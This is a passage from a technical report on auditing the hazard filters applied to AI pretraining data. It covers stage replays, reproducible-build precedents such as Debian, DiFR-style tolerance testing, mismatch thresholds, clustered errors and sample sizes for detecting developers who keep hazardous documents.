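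*File-based localization of numerical perturbations in data analysis pipelines* (Salari, Kiar and colleagues, 2020) describes Spot, a tool that compares two runs of a brain-scan pipeline stage by stage. The researchers processed scans from 20 people on two versions of an operating system. Spot compares the files each program writes on the two systems. If the files differ, Spot marks the program and copies the files from one system to the other before the next program starts.

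One of the pipelines, FreeSurfer, ran about 4,000 processes per person. Spot found only one FreeSurfer program that gave different results on the two systems, and only for 10 of the 20 people. Yet when Salari and colleagues ran everything without replacing files, FreeSurfer's final brain maps differed widely, because its inputs from an earlier pipeline already differed. Someone who looked only at the final maps could easily have blamed FreeSurfer.

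Salari and colleagues took two further precautions that an auditor could copy. They processed each scan twice on the same system, which exposed two programs that used random numbers without a fixed seed. They also ran the comparison in both directions, since the result can depend on which system supplies the files.

### An extraction fault that looks like a missed hazard

Suppose a research institute publishes an article about a virus, with a table of results. A news site reprints it without the table but adds a paragraph on laboratory methods. The original run's extraction tool included tables, but the developer didn't record this setting, and the rerun leaves them out. Deduplication keeps the longest copy in each cluster, and the hazard filter removes documents that score above 0.0105. The lengths and scores are invented.

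| Step | Original run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction: institute's page | 1,050 words | 950 words |
| Extraction: news site's page | 1,000 words | 1,000 words |
| Similarity of the two texts | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Copy that deduplication keeps | institute's | news site's |
| Classifier score of that copy | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Hazard decision | keep | remove |

If the auditor pairs documents by cluster, this looks like a missed hazard, because the original run kept an article that the rerun removed. From the final outputs alone, the auditor couldn't tell whether extraction, deduplication, the blocklist or the classifier caused the difference.

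If the developer stored each stage's output, the auditor can replay the stages separately:

| Stage replayed | Stored input | Result | Matches the original run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | raw pages | institute's page has 950 words | no |
| Deduplication | original extracted text | keeps the institute's page | yes |
| Blocklist and classifier | original deduplicated text | score of 0.006, keep | yes |

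Only the extraction stage fails, so the fault is there. The auditor can confirm this by re-enabling tables in extraction and rerunning every stage on these pages. The original hazard filter never received the news site's copy, so the paragraph on laboratory methods didn't reach training through either page.

The auditor could have detected the difference in extraction from hashes of each stage's output alone, but replaying deduplication requires the text. One copy of the text of the web documents in Deep Ignorance would take about 2 terabytes at four bytes per token.

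### Full and sampled reruns

The blocklist and the classifier process each document using only its own text, so an auditor can check them on a random sample. The sample has to come from the filter's input, since its output contains no removed documents.

Rerunning the filter on a random sample doesn't work for deduplication. A random 1% sample contains both members of a given duplicate pair only about once in 10,000 draws, so a rerun would find almost no duplicates. The auditor needs either the whole collection or the original run's stored list of duplicate clusters. With the list, the auditor can check a random sample of clusters, including whether the right copy survived. According to Together AI's *RedPajama V2 FAQ*, that corpus comes with files of MinHash signatures and lists of duplicate documents, so outsiders have some of what they would need. Reproducing a rule like Dahir's 15% cut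 also requires the whole collection, unless the developer stored the cutoff score.

The developer must not be able to specially prepare the documents that will be sampled. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a solution to this problem for training runs. One scientist publishes the root of a hash tree covering the run's stored states. A second scientist then reruns randomly chosen segments of the run from those states and checks the stored data against the root.

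A developer could similarly publish a root for each stage of the filter before the auditor draws a sample. For each sampled document, the developer would supply the text, the decision and the 29 neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, which total less than a kilobyte. If the recalculated root matches the published one, the developer hasn't changed that record since publishing the root. In *SciCheck*, the scientist keeps the sampled segments and deletes the rest to save storage. A developer with a duty to delete raw text could do the same, but nobody could then rerun the filter on the deleted documents if the sample revealed a fault.

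The auditor can use a sample to estimate how often the two runs give different results, but only a full rerun can identify every affected document. It makes sense to sample first, then rerun a whole stage if its results look wrong.

### What a full rerun costs

The original filtering run by O'Brien and colleagues took 1.5 days on 80 H100s, and a full rerun would take about as long. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, about 18% of the 15,600 needed to train one model, yet they describe the filtering in their blog post as "less than a 1% increase in total FLOPS" (arithmetic operations).

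The paper puts the increase at 0.83%. Its main text attributes this figure to filtering with ModernBERT, but the breakdown in the appendix also includes the cost of building the filter:

| Job | Operations | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting terms and labelling with Llama | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
| Generating synthetic documents | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 6.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
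| Filtering both datasets | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.25% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |

An auditor with the stored blocklist and classifier needs to repeat only the filtering. Filtering accounted for a much larger share of the GPU time than of the operations because each GPU performed about 7 trillion operations per second during filtering, compared with 558 trillion during training.

O'Brien and colleagues don't explain the gap, but several causes are likely. Their estimate leaves out the blocklist, which runs on CPUs, and the GPUs may have sat idle waiting for it. Reading and writing hundreds of millions of documents also takes time but almost no arithmetic. A small classifier working on short texts may not use an H100's full capacity, and better batching could reduce the GPU time.

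An auditor could save most of the GPU time by running the blocklist, which needs no GPU, on every document and the classifier only on a sample. At the original run's average rate, classifying a random 1% of the escalated documents would take at most 29 GPU-hours.

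## What mismatch rate should count as failure

No published standard appears to set a mismatch rate at which a rerun of a hazard filter fails. The closest precedent is in software, where some projects accept no mismatch. An auditor could adopt that rule, allow as much variation as honest reruns show, or judge the differing documents by how much they could change the model. Honest reruns can change the filter's decision on a handful to tens of thousands of the 34.5 million escalated web documents in Deep Ignorance, so the choice of rule can determine the result of an audit.

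### Requiring exact equality

The Reproducible Builds project helps people check whether a program came from its published source code. Its *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the specified output files bit for bit. Checkers usually compare hashes, so a single changed bit counts as failure.

With a limit of zero mismatches, nobody has to decide which differences are harmless, and an attacker can't hide a change among the tolerated ones. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* gives the example of two builds that differ only in a timestamp or in the name of the person who built them. The difference is probably harmless, but someone has to investigate to be sure, which can take real work. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* adds that several independent parties can agree on the correct result and treat any deviation as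 suspect.

Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, now blocks new packages from its testing branch, where it prepares the next release, unless it can reproduce them. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced this rule in May. The rule also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. More than 98% of builds already matched on every type of processor, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*.

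Debian began blocking unreproducible packages only once nearly all packages could pass. By contrast, an honest rerun of a hazard filter with a GPU classifier can fail a hash comparison because the batch size changed, so a failure wouldn't distinguish rounding from tampering. Developers can make the scores repeatable with moderate overhead, but mostly by preparing before the original run.

Supporters of exactness can reply that the developer chooses which outputs have to match. The definition of a reproducible software build normally leaves out build logs, and a filter's developer could similarly compare only the filter's decisions, not its raw scores. Notes from a Reproducible Builds working session reject special comparison programs that ignore known differences and recommend removing the unreproducible parts during the build instead.

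Much of a hazard filter can also meet the strict rule already. Blocklist matches, chunk boundaries and the final comparison with the threshold should come out the same every time, so zero mismatches is a fair limit for these steps. If the developer stored the classifier's scores, the auditor can recompute every decision from them. With a threshold of 0.0105, for example, keeping a document with a stored score of 0.0112 was an error that GPU variation can't explain.

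Gevers (2026), in *Re*, a follow-up to the Debian announcement, distinguishes stress-testing whether a package builds reproducibly from using the recorded build information to reproduce the files that Debian ships. The second test matters more to users. An auditor should likewise begin by rerunning the filter with the recorded GPU model and batch size, because the audit is meant to determine whether this filter produced this corpus.

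### Allowing the variation that honest reruns show

For the classifier, the auditor can measure a tolerance instead of choosing one. The auditor scores the same documents several times, varying only the details that the developer's record doesn't specify, and counts how often the decisions differ. If the original run differs from a rerun about as much as the reruns differ from each other, rounding can explain the mismatch. The limit then fits the particular classifier and hardware, and an honest developer doesn't fail for using a different batch size.

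*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) develops a method of this kind for checking companies that run language models for customers. A provider might run a more coarsely rounded version of the model to save money, or might have a bug. A verifier can compare the provider's text with the output of a trusted copy, but because of small numerical differences, even an honest provider's text won't always match.

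The method uses the way a program picks each token. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the program adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can recreate them. The verifier feeds the provider's text through the trusted copy and calculates a gap at each position:

gap = total for the verifier's top token − total for the provider's token

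The gap is the difference between the totals for the verifier's top token and the provider's token, so it is zero if both picked the same token. If the verifier's top token has a total of 12.40 and the provider's has 12.38, rounding could easily have reversed their order, but rounding is a poor explanation if the provider's token has 9.10. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

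In DiFR, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier. Even so, the method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from an unmodified one almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing some intermediate results in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

Much of this also applies to filtering. Karvonen and colleagues say that counting exact matches is a worse test because it treats a gap of 0.02 the same as a gap of 3.30. The auditor of a filter can instead measure how far a flipped document's score is from the threshold. The auditor doesn't need a shared seed, because a classifier makes no random choices when it scores a document.

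A vague record can increase the measured tolerance a developer is allowed. If the developer didn't record the number format or GPU model, the auditor has to try several, and the differences among them may be at least as large as a real fault. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs of a 30-billion-parameter model from different GPUs, the average gap no longer reliably revealed a small change in the randomness setting (a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0), although it did when the equipment matched. They also left one honest program out of the main pool because its ordinary differences were about as large as a fault they wanted to detect.

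An auditor can limit this problem by calibrating on the narrowest set-up that the record supports. Where the record has gaps, the auditor should call the result inconclusive instead of widening the tolerance. The auditor can also introduce a known fault, such as a slightly wrong threshold, and check that the comparison detects it.

DiFR's averages work well for detecting a fault that affects all of a provider's output, but less well for finding a few bad documents. If someone slipped 50 weapons protocols back into a training corpus, an average over 34.5 million documents would barely change, so an auditor of a filter also has to look at individual flips.

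### Judging by the effect on the model

A hazard filter is meant to keep a model from learning hazardous information, so the limit on mismatches could depend on what the mismatched documents contain as well as how many there are. Ten detailed protocols might matter more than ten thousand articles about hospital budgets.

Setting a numerical threshold for the mismatch rate requires knowing how much leftover hazardous text restores a capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with how the answer depends on text quality and model size. Testing it directly means training a model on each version of the corpus.

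Some experiments suggest that even a small amount of missed text matters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. The model learned noticeably more Spanish with a filter that caught 99% of the Spanish text than with a perfect filter. The missed 1% was about 7 million tokens, by the paper's figures. For comparison, 0.01% of the web documents in Deep Ignorance contain about 50 million tokens at average length. But the Spanish model had only 64 million parameters, and learning to predict simple Spanish is very different from learning to make a weapon.

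The random label flips in Rathi and Radford's experiment give a rough idea of how much rounding could matter. Their classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. If a share r of its decisions flips at random, the error rate becomes:

0.11 + 0.78 × r

The overall flip rate in Khatri's tests, r = 0.076%, raises the error rate only from 11% to 11.06%. Random flips from rounding are therefore unlikely to matter much, but flips concentrated among the most hazardous documents could matter far more.

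Other results are more reassuring. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia and compared a filter that removed only biology articles with one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The narrower filter must have left some biology in the neighbouring subjects. Yet attackers who retrained the models to recover the missing knowledge needed 85 million tokens of biology with the narrower filter and 92 million with the broader one, a difference of 8%. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood retraining that went through all 24,453 hazardous papers twice. A few hundred leftover documents look minor beside that, although a model may learn more from the same text during pretraining than afterwards.

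The timing of hazardous text in training may also matter. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of maths and coding test questions into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. Scores on those tests jumped, but the advantage faded and could come close to zero by the end. If hazardous text behaves similarly, a hazardous document left in the data near the end of training is more worrying than one near the start, which would justify a stricter limit for the annealing data. The analogy is weak, though, because remembering test answers isn't the same as acquiring a skill.

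Even a corpus with no known hazardous documents left in it doesn't guarantee a safe model. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained without any images that a filter labelled unsafe still produced unsafe images 13–23% of the time. The filter missed far too few unsafe images to explain this. The result may not apply to text, where a model needs specific facts to give useful instructions.

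None of this supports a particular percentage, but it does suggest limiting the number of clearly hazardous documents left in the corpus rather than their share of it. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. A fixed percentage would allow ten times as many hazardous documents in a corpus ten times as large.

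Experts can also judge a document's content without knowing the exact dose that would be dangerous. They can tell a budget report from a protocol, and the auditor can use the experts' judgement to decide how serious a mismatch is. Whether the developer ran the filter as recorded is a separate question, because even harmless mismatches can be evidence of a false record.

### Why one overall percentage misleads

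A mismatch limit of 0.01% would allow about 41,000 differences among the 410 million web documents in Deep Ignorance. The extra-weak filter removed only 0.94% of those documents, about 3.85 million, so 41,000 is about 1% of what it removed. If every difference were a document that the original run removed and the rerun kept, the filter would lose about 1% of its effect by document count, and more if those documents were the most hazardous.

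The same limit would also fail an honest developer at the high end of the flip rates measured for bf16. Those rates imply that an honest rerun would flip the filter's decision on 26,000 to 67,000 web documents, or 0.006% to 0.016% of them. At the low end, a dishonest developer could restore about 15,000 hazardous documents and stay within the limit.

The overall share of documents removed is even easier to manipulate. Karvonen and colleagues defeated a simpler test than DiFR, based on the average probability of the provider's tokens, by adjusting a faulty model's temperature until its average looked right. Similarly, a developer could keep 1,000 hazardous documents, remove 1,000 harmless ones and still report the expected number of removals.

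### A test for the classifier

A better test starts with a stage replay, which gives the classifier the same text as in the original run. The auditor then needs the original decision on each document and, ideally, the classifier's original score.

The auditor first measures how much the results of honest reruns normally vary. If the reruns use identical settings on one machine, the scores will probably match bit for bit, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that honest runs never differ. The reruns should therefore vary whatever could have differed from the original run, such as the batch size if the developer didn't record it. The auditor then records how many documents flip from kept to removed, how many flip from removed to kept, and how far scores near the threshold move.

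Next, the auditor compares the original run with a rerun, counting documents that only the original removed separately from those that only the rerun removed. Suppose the developer recorded a threshold of 0.0105 but used 0.0115. The original run would have kept documents that scored between the two values, and the rerun would remove them. At the rough density estimated earlier (6.9% of escalated documents per logit unit), this would affect about 220,000 documents, nearly all of them removed only by the rerun. Each would score so close to the threshold that, on its own, it would look like a rounding error.

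The auditor then checks how far each flipped document's score is from the threshold. A score can cross the threshold only if it moves at least that far. Kasa and colleagues prove a similar rule for a classifier's most probable label, which can change only if the probabilities move enough to close the gap between the leading classes. If scores near the threshold never move by more than 0.1 logits in honest reruns, rounding can explain a flip only if the document's rerun score is between about 0.0095 and 0.0116. If the original run kept a document that scores 0.30 in the rerun, something other than rounding must have caused the flip.

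The 0.1 figure has to come from the honest reruns. Using the difference between a flipped document's two scores would be circular, because every flip falls within that distance of the threshold by definition.

The largest score change in a sample isn't a strict limit either. If the auditor calibrates on 345,000 documents, about one in every 345,000 others, or about 100 of the 34.5 million, will have a larger score change than any in the sample. Only those whose scores cross the threshold would flip.

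Finally, experts read the documents whose flips rounding can't explain, starting with possible missed hazards. The auditor also looks for a shared cause, such as a common source file or processing date. Reading 200 of these documents at five minutes each would take about 17 hours.

### Two cases with 34.5 million documents

How well counting works depends on the normal flip rate. The table compares a rate of 1 in 100,000, which is plausible if both runs used fp32, with the 0.076% from Khatri's tests. The standard deviation is the typical random variation in the total number of flips. If flips are independent, it is roughly the square root of the expected number.

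| | 1 flip in 100,000 | 0.076% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected honest flips | 345 | 26,000 |
| Standard deviation | 19 | 160 |
| Effect of a 10% error in the estimated rate | 35 | 2,600 |
| Total with 1,000 extra flips | 1,345 | 27,000 |

In the low-noise case, 1,000 extra flips are easy to detect because they bring the total to almost four times the expected number, which no reasonable error in the estimate would explain.

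With 26,000 expected flips, another 1,000 would put the total about six standard deviations above expectation if the auditor knew the normal rate exactly. But the auditor has only an estimate of the rate, and if it is 10% too high, as many as 2,600 improper flips could be present without raising the total above what the auditor expects. The relative error of the estimate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of flips in the calibration. To be 95% confident of the rate to within 10%, the auditor needs about 400 calibration flips, which requires roughly 530,000 documents. For 1,000 extra flips to stand out by three standard deviations, the auditor would need about 8,100 calibration flips from 10.7 million documents, nearly a third of the full set. Scoring those documents once would take up to about 900 GPU-hours.

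Comparing the two directions requires a less precise estimate of the rate, because an error in the estimate affects both directions equally and mostly cancels out when the auditor subtracts one count from the other. If honest flips are equally likely in both directions, the difference should be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 160. If the original run wrongly kept 1,000 extra documents, the difference would be about 1,000. The calibration has to confirm that honest flips are evenly split, because even a split of 51% to 49% would produce a difference of about 520.

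The distance check helps most. In the annealing data, the filter removed about 53% of escalated documents. By a rough density estimate, only about 0.7% of escalated documents, or about 1.3% of those removed, scored within 0.1 logits above the threshold. If a developer secretly kept 1,000 randomly chosen documents that the filter should have removed, only about 13 would score close enough to the threshold to look like rounding errors. The developer could instead keep only documents just above the threshold, but among the documents that should be removed, the classifier rates those least likely to be hazardous.

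### When errors come in clusters

These standard deviations assume that each document flips independently, but one cause can flip many documents together. For example, hundreds of pages may share a template and score almost the same, or one machine may have used a different number format for every document it processed.

If flips come in clusters of c documents, the standard deviation of the total is about:

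√(c × expected number of flips)

With clusters of 50, the standard deviation of the flip count rises from 19 to about 130 in the low-noise case, where 1,000 extra flips still stand out clearly. In the noisier case it rises from 160 to about 1,150, so 1,000 extra flips would be unremarkable. An auditor who used the simple formula, which ignores clustering, would calculate that those 1,000 flips were six standard deviations above the expected count and might accuse an honest developer.

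Real clusters vary in size, and a few large ones can account for most of the flips. The auditor can estimate the true variation by comparing complete honest reruns, or by dividing the corpus into blocks by website, source file or machine and measuring how much the number of flips varies between blocks. Grouping the flips this way can also reveal the cause, for example if one machine produced most of them.

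### How large a sample has to be

For an auditor who can't afford a full rerun, the rule behind the earlier 3/n limit also gives the size of random sample to check. If a share p of documents has a certain fault, finding at least one of them with 95% confidence takes a sample of:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Suppose a developer wrongly kept 1,000 of the 34.5 million escalated documents. The rate p would be about 0.0029%, so the auditor would need to sample about 103,500 documents. Scoring them would take at most about 9 GPU-hours.

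The auditor also has to recognise the fault. At a normal flip rate of 0.076%, the sample would contain about 79 normal flips and three improper ones. A total of 82 is too close to 79 to reveal the fault, so the auditor would have to pick out the three by their distance from the threshold. If the normal flip rate were 1 in 100,000, the sample would contain only about one normal flip alongside the three improper ones.

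The formula works only if the auditor chooses documents individually. Suppose the escalated documents are in 20,000 files of 1,725 each, and a crash caused wrong decisions for every document in one file. A sample of 60,000 documents drawn individually from all the files has a 95% chance of including at least one document from the faulty file. If the auditor instead takes 35 whole files, also about 60,000 documents, the chance of including the faulty file is less than 0.2%.

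A clean sample doesn't prove that there are no faults. If the auditor checks 103,500 documents and finds no unexplained flips, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1,000 of the 34.5 million documents have one. If even ten flips would be unacceptable, the auditor would have to sample more than a quarter of the documents, and might as well rerun the whole stage.

### Passed, failed or inconclusive

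An audit needs a third result besides pass and fail, because an auditor sometimes can't tell whether a mismatch is the developer's fault. The table shows how the auditor could classify the main findings.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| The blocklist gives different matches on the same stored text, with the recorded code and settings | failed |
| Stored decisions contradict the stored scores and threshold | failed |
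| The auditor traces unexplained flips to a setting that differs from the record | failed |
| The exact steps match, flips in both directions are within the normal range, and none is too far from the threshold | passed |
| The developer didn't record the number format, and the flips would be normal in bf16 but not in fp32 | inconclusive |
| Too many inputs are missing to rule out a serious mismatch | inconclusive |

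A failure means that the recorded procedure didn't produce the recorded output. It doesn't show that the developer cheated or that the model is dangerous. If the filter removed too many harmless articles because of an outdated configuration file, the failure has little effect on safety. But if it skipped a file full of virology papers, that could be a reason to retrain the model.

A few flips may remain unexplained after the auditor has looked for a cause. If they are harmless and no more numerous than the calibration predicts, the auditor can reasonably pass the filter and list the flips in the report. If the original run kept even one clearly hazardous document that scores far above the threshold, the auditor should not pass the filter until someone finds out why.

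The auditor can also give separate results for different parts of the filter. If 3% of the raw documents are missing, the auditor could report a pass for the 97% that were checked and an inconclusive result for the missing 3%.

A developer with something to hide would prefer an inconclusive result to a failure, and could get one by losing records the audit needs. To remove that incentive, whoever requires the audit should specify the necessary records before the original run and treat missing any of them as a breach in itself. Debian's approach to exceptions would also work here. Gevers accepts that some packages will need an exception, but asks the maintainer to apply for it and explain why the problem can't be fixed.
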